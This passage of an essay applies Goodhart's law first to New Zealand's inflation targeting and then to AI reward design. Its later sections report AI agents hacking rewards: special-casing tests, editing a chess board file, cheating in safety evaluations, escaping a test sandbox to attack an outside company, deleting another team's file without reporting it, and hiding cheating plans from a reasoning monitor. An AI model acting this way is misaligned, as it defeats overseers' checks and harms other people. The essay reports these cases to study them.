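Haworth and colleagues say that the index in effect treated every shock as the kind in the first column. The Asian financial crisis, which began soon after the Bank adopted the index, was the kind in the second. It reduced demand for New Zealand's exports and their prices, and a drought hit farms in the same months. The currency fell quickly and the Bank eased only slightly as measured by the index, so interest rates rose in early 1998 as the economy headed into recession. They began falling in the middle of the year and reached about 4.5% by its end.

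Under the index, rates went up without anyone having to decide to raise them, though the Bank could have prevented the rise by announcing a much lower level for the index. Svensson suspects that the Bank would have wanted stronger reasons for raising rates so far if it had been setting an interest rate directly.

The economists Engelbrecht and Loomes estimated the relationship between interest rates and the currency over successive ten-week periods. They found that the index had made the two systematically tend to move in opposite directions, unlike in Australia, and concluded that it had worsened economic performance. The opposite movement follows almost directly from the formula, because holding the index steady means raising *i* whenever *e* falls. This movement shows that traders were following the Bank's wishes, and the harm came from the kind of shock that occurred.

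The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary policy implementation*, a notice to financial markets dated 8 February 1999, announced that the Official Cash Rate, an ordinary policy interest rate, would replace the index. The change took effect in March. Michael Cullen, who became finance minister that December, later called the index "mechanistic, clumsy and confusing" in a statement published in Scoop's *Monetary Policy Review*.

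The index is closer than the inflation target to what Goodhart had in mind. It was a fixed-weight proxy for the effect of policy on the economy, and the Bank gave it up after 21 months while keeping the inflation target. However, there had probably never been a sound relationship that could collapse under pressure. Estimates of the right weight varied widely, and in October 1997 Svensson presented a paper at the Bank showing that such an index might at best summarise the effect of policy on output, but not on inflation.

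### Svensson's review

In May 2000 Cullen asked Svensson to review New Zealand's monetary policy. The terms of reference excluded the goal of price stability, so the review could judge how the Bank had pursued its target but not whether it should have had one.

Svensson mostly criticizes the Bank's timing in the early 1990s. The Bank kept policy too loose in 1992 and 1993, and annual growth reached almost 7% in the first half of 1994. If it had tightened sooner, it could have kept interest rates and the currency lower in 1994 and 1995. Svensson excuses the mistake because the Bank had no other country's experience to learn from, and he knew of no significant group of outsiders who had called for tighter policy at the time.

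Svensson found the next two years harder to judge. Interest rates were around seven points above inflation, although inflation was not much more than a point above the middle of the range. In June 1996 the Bank forecast that inflation would fall to the bottom of the range by the end of 1998, which suggests that policy was too tight. But inflation stayed between 1 and 2%, despite the drought and the Asian crisis, which suggests that it was not. He concluded that policy had been about right or somewhat tight. The stability of inflation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the currency was falling by then and pushing up import prices.

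He was much more critical of the Monetary Conditions Index, which he called a significant departure from the best international practice. The index had made interest rates, and possibly output, more volatile than necessary. The Bank acknowledged that it should have switched to a cash rate earlier.

Svensson also found that the Bank had not practised *strict* inflation targeting in 1995 and 1996. Strict targeting means returning inflation to target as fast as possible, whatever happens to output, and the Bank had allowed itself more time. In 1995, inflation of 2.2% had still set off a formal review of the governor, but by December 2000 the Bank was allowing much longer. A weaker currency, higher oil prices and a tax on cigarettes had pushed inflation to 4%, one percentage point above the range, and the Bank left its interest rate alone because it expected the effect to pass.

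The Bank made this change under the same governor and without a new measure. It now looked one to two years ahead instead of six to twelve months, and people had come to trust that inflation would return to target. Svensson thinks a stricter approach at the start may have helped earn that trust. If so, the later flexibility depended partly on a policy that hurt exporters in the mid-1990s.

Some people had asked Svensson to recommend extra instruments that would spare exporters, such as controls on foreign capital. He thought such measures would be ineffective or too costly. His main proposal was to replace the single decision-maker with a committee of five of the Bank's own staff, because another governor might cope less well under pressure. The government did not adopt this proposal.

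### House prices, debt and the crisis of 2008

In the 2000s, critics shifted from objecting to how central banks pursued low inflation to asking whether low inflation was hiding other problems. Axel Leijonhufvud, a Swedish economist, warned in 2007 that cheap imports were holding down American consumer prices while easy credit drove up the price of assets such as houses. If so, steady inflation was no evidence that interest rates were at the right level.

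Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, of the Bank for International Settlements, argued in 2002 that dangerous booms in credit and property can build up while inflation is low. They thought a credible central bank might make this more likely. If firms and unions trust the target, they are slower to raise prices and wages when demand is strong, so the signs of overheating appear first in borrowing and property.

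In *Inflation Targeting: A Monetary Policy Regime Whose Time Has Come and Gone*, a later study for the Mercatus Center, David Beckworth argues that inflation targets lead central banks to respond wrongly when rising productivity makes goods cheaper to produce. Suppose total spending grows by 4% a year, output by 2% and prices by 2%. New technology then raises output growth to 4%. If spending growth stayed the same, prices would stop rising, and this would do no harm. But a central bank with a 2% target would consider inflation too low and cut interest rates until spending grew by 6%. People would borrow more, and asset prices would soar. Beckworth believes that the Federal Reserve responded in this way between the late 1990s and about 2004, and so helped fuel the housing boom. He proposes that central banks instead aim for steady growth in total spending and let inflation vary.

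Only Borio and Lowe's argument is an example of Goodhart's law, because in it the link between steady prices and a sound economy weakens as a result of the target's success. The CPI still measures consumer prices correctly, but low inflation becomes a weaker sign that the economy is sound. In the other two arguments, imports or technology weaken the link, and would have done so even if no central bank had targeted inflation.

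New Zealand also had a housing boom, but easy money doesn't explain it well, since the Bank's policy rate reached 8.25% in 2007. Thirkell-White (2019), in *New Zealand Reserve Bank Reform phase one*, describes how high interest rates attracted foreign investors, whose money passed through the banks into property and also pushed up the currency. Raising rates to restrain the boom therefore brought in some of the money that financed it. Lower rates might not have been better, though, because they would also have encouraged people to borrow.

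By early 2007 New Zealand had fast-rising house prices, heavily indebted households, a large external deficit and a currency that many thought overvalued. The government asked for another inquiry. According to McDermott and Williams, the Bank replied that there was no compelling evidence that its framework had caused these problems, though it admitted that it had been slow to recognise how strongly demand and housing were pushing up inflation. It thought the solutions lay mostly outside the framework, and suggested measures such as adjusting migration to the state of the economy, making the housing supply more responsive, and changing parts of the tax system.

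The Bank was defending its own record, but its argument has some merit. A shortage of houses and a tax system that favours property would push up house prices under any monetary policy. Still, the Bank was asking others to deal with problems that its own interest rate affected, and the government adopted none of its suggestions. The parliamentary committee recommended no change when it reported in September 2008, the month the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

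### Whether other tools can do the job

The usual reply to these critics is that central banks should reserve interest rates for controlling inflation and keep the financial system safe with *macroprudential* rules, which limit lending across the banking system. In October 2013, for example, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand restricted mortgages that were large relative to the value of the house. This approach separates the two tasks, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends, but the same institution does both.

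A second tool is most useful when the goals conflict. New Zealand's lending limits at first worked in the same direction as monetary policy, because house prices were rising and the Bank expected inflation to pick up. When the outlook for inflation later weakened, a Bank with only an interest rate would have had to choose between cutting it to raise inflation and keeping it up to restrain house prices.

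Franklin Allen, Jae Hyoung Kim and Ansgar Walther doubt that such rules are strong enough. They presented a paper at the Riksbank's conference in May 2024, which Laséen and colleagues summarise. Their main example is China, where property prices rose enormously from the early 2000s despite many attempts to regulate the market. Chinese savers had few good alternatives to property, because the stock market paid much lower returns. The paper also includes a simple model in which a central bank prevents bank runs by supplying money freely. This may raise inflation, which in the model helps spread losses across the economy. Allen and his co-authors conclude that a central bank's mandate should cover both price stability and financial stability.

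The model leaves out the harm that high inflation does, so it can't show how much extra inflation a safer financial system is worth. It also leaves out some of the damage a crisis does, and including it would strengthen the paper's case. China shows only that rules can fail where savers have nowhere else to put their money. Frank Smets, of the European Central Bank, replied that research clearly supports the effectiveness of lending rules. But he said that in practice officials are reluctant to tighten the rules during a boom, and borrowers find ways round them. British banks and their customers found ways round the corset in the 1970s.

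Central bankers disagree about what to do when regulation falls short. One option is *leaning against the wind*, which means keeping interest rates higher than inflation alone would justify to restrain a boom. Ida Wolden Bache, governor of Norway's central bank, said the bank had done this in 2016–17 and again in early 2022, although it regards regulation as the first line of defence. Donald Kohn, formerly of the Federal Reserve, preferred to improve regulation, partly because leaning against the wind can leave inflation too low.

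### How governments widened the mandate and narrowed it again

In the 1990s Mervyn King described a central banker who cares only about inflation, and not at all about output, as an "inflation nutter". New Zealand's 1989 Act, with its single objective, could be read as requiring the central bank to behave this way. Over the next three decades governments added other considerations.

| Date | Change | Background |
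|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | The Bank must seek to avoid "unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate" | A new Labour-led government, after the swings of the 1990s and the 1998 recession |
| 2012 | The Bank must "have regard to the efficiency and soundness of the financial system" and monitor asset prices | The global financial crisis |
| 2018–19 | The Bank must also support "maximum sustainable employment" | A Labour-led government whose parties had accused the Bank of caring too little about jobs |
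| December 2023 | Parliament removes the employment objective | A new National-led government, with inflation still above the range |

The early additions changed less than they seem to. The Bank regarded the 1999 clause as confirming what it already did, and the Act had required it to consider the soundness of the financial system long before 2012. But the clauses gave critics a standard for judging the Bank. Under the 1999 wording, a governor who repeated the swings of the mid-1990s would have had to explain why they were necessary.

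The employment objective was a bigger step, because the Act itself set it alongside price stability. The government deliberately set no numerical target for it. McDermott and Williams explain that unemployment can fall because the economy is strong, or because people have given up looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed. Either kind of fall would have counted as success under a target for the unemployment rate.

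The National and ACT parties opposed the change. Thirkell-White reports that National argued the new objective was unnecessary if it made no difference to policy, and otherwise diluted the goal of price stability. The Bank's own research on such mandates elsewhere suggested that the new objective would make little difference. Thirkell-White adds that it did nothing about the exchange rate, the most persistent local complaint.

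When National returned to office in late 2023, it removed the employment objective but kept the clause about unnecessary instability. It argued that the Bank should concentrate on inflation. Inflation had reached 7.3% while the objective was in force, which made the change easy to defend. But inflation had also surged in countries whose central banks had no such objective, so the timing is poor evidence that the objective was to blame.

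King has warned against both extremes. At the 2024 conference he said that giving central banks too broad a responsibility could undermine the credibility of their inflation targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does not capture this danger. A bank with several unranked goals can excuse almost any result by pointing to the goal it came closest to meeting, and the public then has less reason to expect 2% inflation.

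### A measure that needed company

The inflation figure did not fail as £M3 did. It was correct in 1996, when inflation was above the range, and in the mid-2000s, when the trouble was in housing and debt. But steady inflation proved to be an unreliable sign that the rest of the economy was in order. Economists had reasons to doubt that sign before the crash, and Borio and Lowe had even suggested that successful targeting would make it less reliable.

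New Zealand supplemented its inflation target soon enough to address the swings of the 1990s, but too late to address financial risk. The swings hurt exporters for several years, but the Bank had lengthened its horizon and dropped the Monetary Conditions Index before the government wrote the new clause. The clause on financial risk came four years after the crisis, and the lending limits came a year later. The delay did relatively little harm because the crisis was mild in New Zealand. The United States and Britain had kept consumer prices just as steady in the years before 2008, but had to rescue large banks with public money.

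None of the added goals had a numerical target, so inflation was still the only one that anybody could easily check. The caretaker with a bonus for warm classrooms would have ignored the goals that were harder to check, but the Bank did not, partly because its incentives to hit the inflation target were weak. A governor with a large bonus for 2% inflation would have had much less reason to worry about "unnecessary instability".

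## Holding a number steady compared with maximising it

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had to keep inflation near 2%, rather than as low as possible. This may explain part of the target's success, whether inflation is the final goal or only a proxy for it. The target was a *set-point*, a level at which someone has to hold a quantity, so that too much and too little both count as misses. A thermostat also has a set-point, but a salesperson on commission does not, because another sale always adds to the pay.

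### What each kind of target rewards

Let M be the measured figure and m* the set-point. An agent told to maximise M has the loss −M, so each one-point rise in M lowers the loss by the same amount. An agent told to hold M at m* has the loss (M − m*)², so each one-point step towards m* lowers the loss by less than the one before, and going past m* raises it again.

For inflation, the equivalent of maximising is pushing the figure down without limit. Suppose inflation is 4% and the target is 2%. Lowering inflation to 3% cuts the squared loss from 4 to 1, and reaching 2% cuts it to 0, but going on to 1% raises it back to 1. A bank told to make inflation as low as possible would value all three steps equally, and would then try to make prices fall.

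A set-point also leaves less to gain from gaming the index. If the target is 2% and inflation is 2.1%, shaving a tenth of a point off the measured rate reduces the squared loss by only 0.01. A bank rewarded for the lowest possible figure would gain 0.1, and another 0.1 from the next tenth. When inflation is below target, as it was in New Zealand for much of the 2010s, understating it makes the bank's record look worse. This advantage disappears if the target is a range with strict limits, like New Zealand's early one, where a tenth of a point could decide whether the bank had met its target.

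### Why the highest score contains the largest errors

Manheim and Garrabrant start from a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the error in the measure.

Suppose an employer gives 1,000 applicants a test. Their ability, G, averages 50, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10. Each score is G plus an error, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Ability and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score's distance from 50. The highest score will be about 96, and the applicant who got it will have an ability of about 73 and an error of about 23. An applicant who scored 60 will have an ability of about 55 and an error of about 5.

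The top scorer is still the best choice, despite the larger error. But if clerical mistakes have added 100 points to one applicant's score, 200 to another's, and so on up to 1,000 to a tenth applicant's, the highest score, about 1,050, almost certainly belongs to the applicant with the largest mistake. That applicant's ability averages 50, so the employer does no better than choosing at random. The mistakes do not affect the choice of an applicant who scored 60, because even the smallest mistake lifts an average applicant to 150.

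The employer wants as much ability as possible, so settling for a score of 60 sacrifices some ability when the errors are ordinary. A central bank gives up nothing comparable by aiming at 2% inflation, since −5% would be worse. Inflation of 2% was also within the range other countries had experienced, though New Zealand had not seen inflation that low for many years.

### How the shape of the errors decides the damage

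In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same model to study the effect of stricter selection. They keep only the options with the highest M and calculate whether M and G still rise together among them. They first assume that the errors are unrelated to the goal.

When the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the harm is mild because the correlation between M and G shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. The harm can be severe when the errors follow a *power law*, under which very large values are much more common. A normal error of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of three, whereas doubling the size of a power-law error may make it only about six times rarer.

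The distribution of the errors matters greatly even for an excellent measure. Suppose M and G have a correlation of 0.99 across all the options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for normal errors implies that M remains a useful guide until the selection is stricter than about one option in 50 billion. With power-law errors and a goal with a fixed maximum, they warn that keeping less than the top 14% may be counterproductive.

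When errors follow a power law, higher scores can indicate worse options. Suppose that, under one such law, errors above any large threshold average 1.5 times that threshold, and that an option needs a score of 10 to pass. A good option, with G = 1, needs an error of at least 9. Errors that large average 13.5, so its score averages 14.5 when it passes. A worthless option, with G = 0, needs an error of at least 10, so its score averages 15 when it passes. As the pass mark rises further, the average G of the options that pass falls back to what a random choice would give.

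The result also depends on how the goal, G, is distributed. If outstanding values of G are more common than huge errors, most of the highest scores belong to outstanding options, and maximising works well.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what the user has already seen. The system's measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539 on the goal. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it shows that the option with the highest measured score can do badly on the goal even when the two correlate fairly well across all options.

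Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal. For normal distributions, the conclusion hardly changes. If the goal has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, the goal accounts for about 80% of a very high score when the two are unrelated. The share is 71% if their covariance is 1, which means they tend to rise together, and 100% if it is −1. In all three cases, raising the score M still raises the goal G, an outcome the paper calls "benign".

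Their other example has power-law errors that tend to be largest where G is lowest. Selecting for high M drives G towards zero, its minimum. G falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, because an extreme error is then stronger evidence of a very low G. They built the example to have this pattern, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually does. But falsified statistics may well follow the same pattern. A government has most reason to understate inflation when true inflation is high, so choosing the lowest reported figure could favour some of the worst records.

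### Which Goodhart effects a set-point prevents

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of Goodhart effect. A set-point helps much more with some than with others.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example from monetary policy | Effect of a set-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the measure also selects its errors | Preferring whichever index shows the lowest inflation | Keeps the errors small if the level is an ordinary one |
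| Extremal | The measure reaches unusual values, where it no longer tracks the goal | Pursuing ever lower inflation until prices fall steeply | Prevents it if the level is familiar |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes its link with the goal | Lowering inflation for a while by pushing up the currency | Limits how far the agent pushes, but leaves the method open |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own ends | British banks moving loans out of £M3 | Does not stop them |

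*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes the extremal type of Goodhart's law as the result of optimising so hard that the outcome is no longer typical. Inflation of 2% is well inside the typical range. The problems inflation targeting did have, such as damage to exporters and credit booms while prices were steady, were mostly of the causal type.

A set-point is not enough to make a target work. Britain's money-supply targets were also ranges to hit rather than instructions to minimise money growth, and the £M3 target still failed. Comparing them with Britain's inflation targets therefore can't show how much the set-point contributed to the success of inflation targeting.

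### AI designs that stop short of the maximum

Researchers have proposed several kinds of AI system that do not look for the highest score. Some use *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the standard version, in which an agent tries options until it finds one above an *aspiration level*, then keeps choosing it.

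*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models, with a method that makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. In a trial that scored harmlessness from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless, which suggests −12 as the threshold. On one set of test questions, the method beat the leading alternative by 22.3% when GPT-4 compared their answers for helpfulness. The method still maximises a helpfulness score, so errors in that score remain as dangerous as before.

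*Quantilization* means choosing at random from the better part of ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Suppose that one ordinary trading plan in 10,000 would cause a crash and is also the most profitable. A maximiser would choose it every time. A quantilizer that ranks plans by profit and draws one at random from the top tenth chooses any given plan at most ten times as often as ordinary traders do, so each draw would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash.

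According to *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quantilization achieves the highest possible score under a given limit on how much more often than usual an agent may take any action. The guarantee depends on how good the agent's ordinary behaviour is, and it weakens if the agent chooses step by step. If the agent draws each of ten steps from the top tenth of its options, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as usual.

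The employer's 1,000 applicants show how these methods differ. The table gives the average ability of the person chosen.

| How the employer chooses | Ordinary errors only | Ten clerical mistakes as well |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 73 | 50 |
| A score of about 60 (set-point) | 55 | 55 |
| First score found above 60 (satisficing) | 59 | 59 |
| Random draw from the top 100 (quantilization) | 62 | 61 |

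Quantilization does best when there are clerical mistakes. All ten affected applicants are in the top 100, but a random draw from the top 100 picks one of them only a tenth of the time. A satisficing employer can also hire one of them by chance. Only the set-point rules them out, but it gives up the most ability.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an *aspiration-based* agent, which aims for an acceptable range on several measures at once. A user might ask for ten oranges or apples in total, at no more than €1 each. After every step, the agent works out which totals it can still reach and keeps the expected total within the range. Usually many courses of action would work, so it can pick a cautious one. The method needs an accurate model of the agent's surroundings. Its guarantee also covers only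 averages, so an agent that bought no fruit half the time and 20 pieces the other half would meet a target of ten.

### Experiments with language models

Designers often improve a language model's answers by *best-of-n* selection. The model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This is the employer's method, and it has the same danger. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the human preferences behind the scores were wrong, which is roughly the rate at which people disagree in practice. In that experiment, the quality of the chosen answers fell once n exceeded 16.

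Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n. They also tested a softer rule that favours higher-scoring answers but doesn't always pick the top one. In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality among the top scorers. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, the softer rule gave about 10% more true quality than best-of-n once n reached about 50. However, tuning the rule requires true quality scores for some answers, and designers use a proxy because such scores are scarce.

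*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but subtracts points from unusual answers, because the scoring model is reliable only on typical ones. This should help with extremal errors, although it may also reject an answer that is unusual because it is very good. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that true quality falls further short of the ideal as the scores become less accurate and as designers relax the penalty for moving away from the original model. Combining several scoring models helps, unless they make the same errors.

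These experiments mostly concern the regressional and extremal types. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says its results are unlikely to capture the adversarial type, because its models were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, but warns that later models might do so.

### A set-point with a button that satisfies it

*Homeostatic* agents copy the way animals regulate hunger or temperature. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three needs, each with a set-point of zero. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They earned one reward for reaching the goal and another for any fall in the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so the sum started at 0.75 and the agents could never earn more than that from their needs.

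Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only two with it. In a different task, the action cut successes from 20 out of 20 to none.

An agent could earn more by pressing the button once or twice and still reaching the goal, which gave at least 1.46, than by pressing it all day. The failed agents earned about 0.7, nearly all of it from keeping their needs low. Their behaviour was close to random, so Metoyer thinks it safer to say that they never learned the task than that they learned to tamper. A penalty of 0.01 per press restored the task in only three of 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.1 restored it in all 20.

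These were small agents in simple worlds, but they show that limiting what an agent can gain from tampering may not be enough to protect the task. A central bank that calculates its own inflation figure, as New Zealand's did until 1997, has a similar opportunity to tamper.

Language models can also fail to keep a quantity at its target even when they gain nothing by missing it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep quantities near a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed them up and down. A model earned one point for each unit it added, but outside a band around the target it lost ten points per unit of deviation. Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two, they often did well at first and then drove one of them far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini took a quantity with a target of 100 to almost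 11,000 above it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that this was not gaming, since it lowered the models' reward. Both models are small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it does show that a model can understand an instruction to hold a level, follow it for dozens of steps, and then stop.

### Certainty has no natural limit, and someone must choose the level

Minimising (M − m*)² is still a form of optimisation. If M varies by chance, the expected loss is

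(average of M − m*)² + variance of M

An agent that is on target on average can therefore always do better by reducing variance. A machine told to make exactly 100 paperclips can count them again, buy a better counter and guard the pile. If it has no other goal, it never has a reason to stop. People who might switch it off add to the uncertainty, so even a modest goal could bring it into conflict with them.

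New Zealand had a mild version of this problem in the 1990s, when the Reserve Bank did some harm by controlling inflation too precisely. The Bank eased the problem by giving itself more time to bring inflation back to target. An AI agent likewise needs an objective that penalises effort or side effects, or one that gives no extra reward for precision within a set band around the target.

Someone must also know the right level to aim for. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds that a satisficing agent's search does not settle when its aspiration level is too high. If the level is too low, the agent may stop at a poor option. New Zealand's officials chose their range without calculating the best rate, but being roughly right was enough because a squared loss is small near its minimum. If 2% is best, aiming at 2.5% gives a squared loss of 0.25, while aiming at 6% gives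 16. The officials also had decades of experience, at home and abroad, of what high and low inflation do to an economy. The designer of an AI system for a new task may have no such experience.

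## What the case implies for the design of AI rewards

Most developers train an AI system to maximize a score, which puts the measure behind it under much more pressure than the CPI ever faced. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI rewards with contracts between people, drawing on contract theory, as Walsh did for central bankers' incentives. Extended to inflation targets, the comparison suggests that designers should reward the outcome itself, prevent the system from influencing how that outcome is measured, expect the best reward to differ from their real goal, and let people revise the reward. Experiments with AI give each suggestion some support, but a central bank is very different from an AI system.

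### How a reward trains a system

In *reinforcement learning*, a common training method, an AI system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The designers need to know how to score the task but not how to do it. But the process strengthens any method that raises the score, including ones the designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

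OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and used the game's points as the reward. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The designers had chosen points as a proxy for racing well, because good racing usually earns them. The system's behavior was *reward hacking*, which means raising the score in ways the designers did not want.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", even when designers are careful. Designers can't foresee every situation, and they can't express everything they value in a form that a program can score.

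### Rewarding the outcome and not a sign of it

New Zealand's officials rejected the monetary base as a target and chose inflation itself. AI developers have a similar choice.

A *learned reward* starts with people comparing pairs of answers and saying which they prefer. A second AI system, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the score. This reward can go wrong if the model mispredicts what people would prefer or if people prefer a wrong answer. An *outcome reward* comes from an automatic check of the result, such as running a program against a set of tests or using a proof checker to verify each step of a mathematical proof.

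The test for inflation targets, which asks how the figure could improve without the goal improving, works for these rewards too.

| Reward | What the designers want | Ways to raise the reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model's prediction | Helpful, accurate answers | Flattering the user, hiding mistakes that people would miss, producing odd text that the reward model overrates |
| Passing a set of tests | A working program | Writing in the expected answers, editing the tests, tampering with the grading program |
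| Passing a proof checker | A proof of a particular theorem | Proving an easier statement that looks similar, exploiting a bug in the checker |

The proof checker gives the best reward signal. If someone else has stated the theorem correctly and the checker is sound, a proof that passes is exactly what the designers wanted. Tests are weaker because they try only a few of the inputs a program might receive.

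Suppose a programmer wants a function that doubles a number, but one test mistakenly expects 3 to give 7. An honest system writes a function that doubles numbers and fails the test, or reports the mistake, while a dishonest one adds a special case that returns 7 for 3. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents harder problems with the same kind of flaw. The instructions forbade special cases and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule.

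How often agents cheated depended heavily on what they knew about the check. Vaid told some lone agents that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 30 out of 68 cheated. In a comparison group of team agents who had not been told this and had no teammates' work to look at, 4 out of 68 cheated. This is close to a direct test of the popular wording of Goodhart's law, because the same tests became a much worse measure of working code once agents knew that passing them was the target.

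Agents can also pass a sound test without doing the work. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, describes a set of tasks in which agents must fix old bugs in public software. Later versions of the software already contain the fixes, so an agent that can access those versions can copy the fixes. On 40 hacking exercises, CAISI caught GPT-5 finding solutions online three times and o3, an older OpenAI model, once.

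New Zealand targeted inflation itself rather than an indicator of it, and it makes sense to reward AI for the intended outcome in the same way. But this protects a reward from gaming only to the extent that the check covers the outcome. The CPI summarises what households across the country pay, and the central bank can't meet its target by adjusting a few prices. But a coding agent can often read every test it has to pass, so it may be able to pass them without writing code that works in other cases.

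### Keeping the measurement out of the agent's reach

Since 1997, Statistics New Zealand has calculated the inflation figure in the governor's agreement, so the Reserve Bank can't alter it. By contrast, AI agents, which act through a computer instead of only answering questions, often work on the same machine as the program that scores them.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told AI models to win against Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them to beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but in 88% of its runs it hacked the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs. Both models are old, but later ones have behaved similarly.

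The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In one set of exercises, agents had to find hidden strings of text by exploiting security flaws. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic took shortcuts or did things the rules prohibited, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. CyberScoop reports that some models probed the evaluation software for the answers and others attacked unrelated systems.

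The most serious case came in July 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The developers had tried and failed to isolate the agents from the outside world and from one another.

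An agent that can't change the measurement may still behave badly. Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read each submission, and the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent in line could see each cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, yet 59 of these 172 agents cheated too.

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests. An agent can't write a special case for an input it has never seen, so hidden tests remove the easiest way to cheat. But they don't prevent harm that the tests don't measure. In Faisal's account, one agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did free the space, so moving the measurement further from the agent would not have helped.

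### Choosing a reward that differs from the goal

In Svensson's model, a government that wants 2% inflation may do best to ask for 0.5%. AI designers have other reasons to assign a reward that differs from what they want.

The clearest evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid summarises. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second system that read this reasoning could detect reward hacking in coding tasks. The researchers then added the second system's verdict to the training reward, so models lost points for reasoning that revealed cheating. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating, but their written reasoning no longer revealed the plan to cheat. The researchers wanted models without dishonest plans, but they rewarded reasoning that looked honest and so lost their way of checking for such plans. They would have done better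 to leave the verdict out of the reward and keep it for monitoring.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give similar advice, applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several tasks to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a fast, legal journey but can hardly score courtesies such as letting another driver in. A weaker reward for speed may therefore produce better driving overall.

They also suggest an opposing approach, which is to reward an AI system for the wider results of its task. This resembles selling a firm to its manager when the owner can't specify everything the manager should do, so that the manager bears all the consequences. A system that labels photographs on a social network might also earn reward for the network's size, its revenue and the absence of bad publicity. Offensive labels would probably lower all three parts of the reward, even if nobody had thought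 to penalise them. But a broad reward gives a capable system more to exploit, since it could avoid bad publicity by hiding its mistakes.

The right advice depends on errors in the reward that designers usually can't see. Svensson could calculate his correction because his model gave the size and direction of the bias. AI designers have no such formula, and most AI tasks have no equivalent of the wage-setters whose expectations lead to inflation bias.

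A common correction penalises a model for moving too far from its behaviour before this stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, found that the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true quality a model reached after moving a given distance, although the paper warned that this result might depend on the settings used. New Zealand's experience and the AI evidence both suggest that a designer should not assume the true goal makes the best reward, but neither shows how to find a better one.

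### Revising the target, and leaving an honest way to miss it

A *complete contract* would state what an agent earns for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that nobody can write one, and that AI rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons. New Zealand's agreements are another example to add to their comparison.

| Why the document is incomplete | AI reward | New Zealand's agreements |
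|---|---|---|
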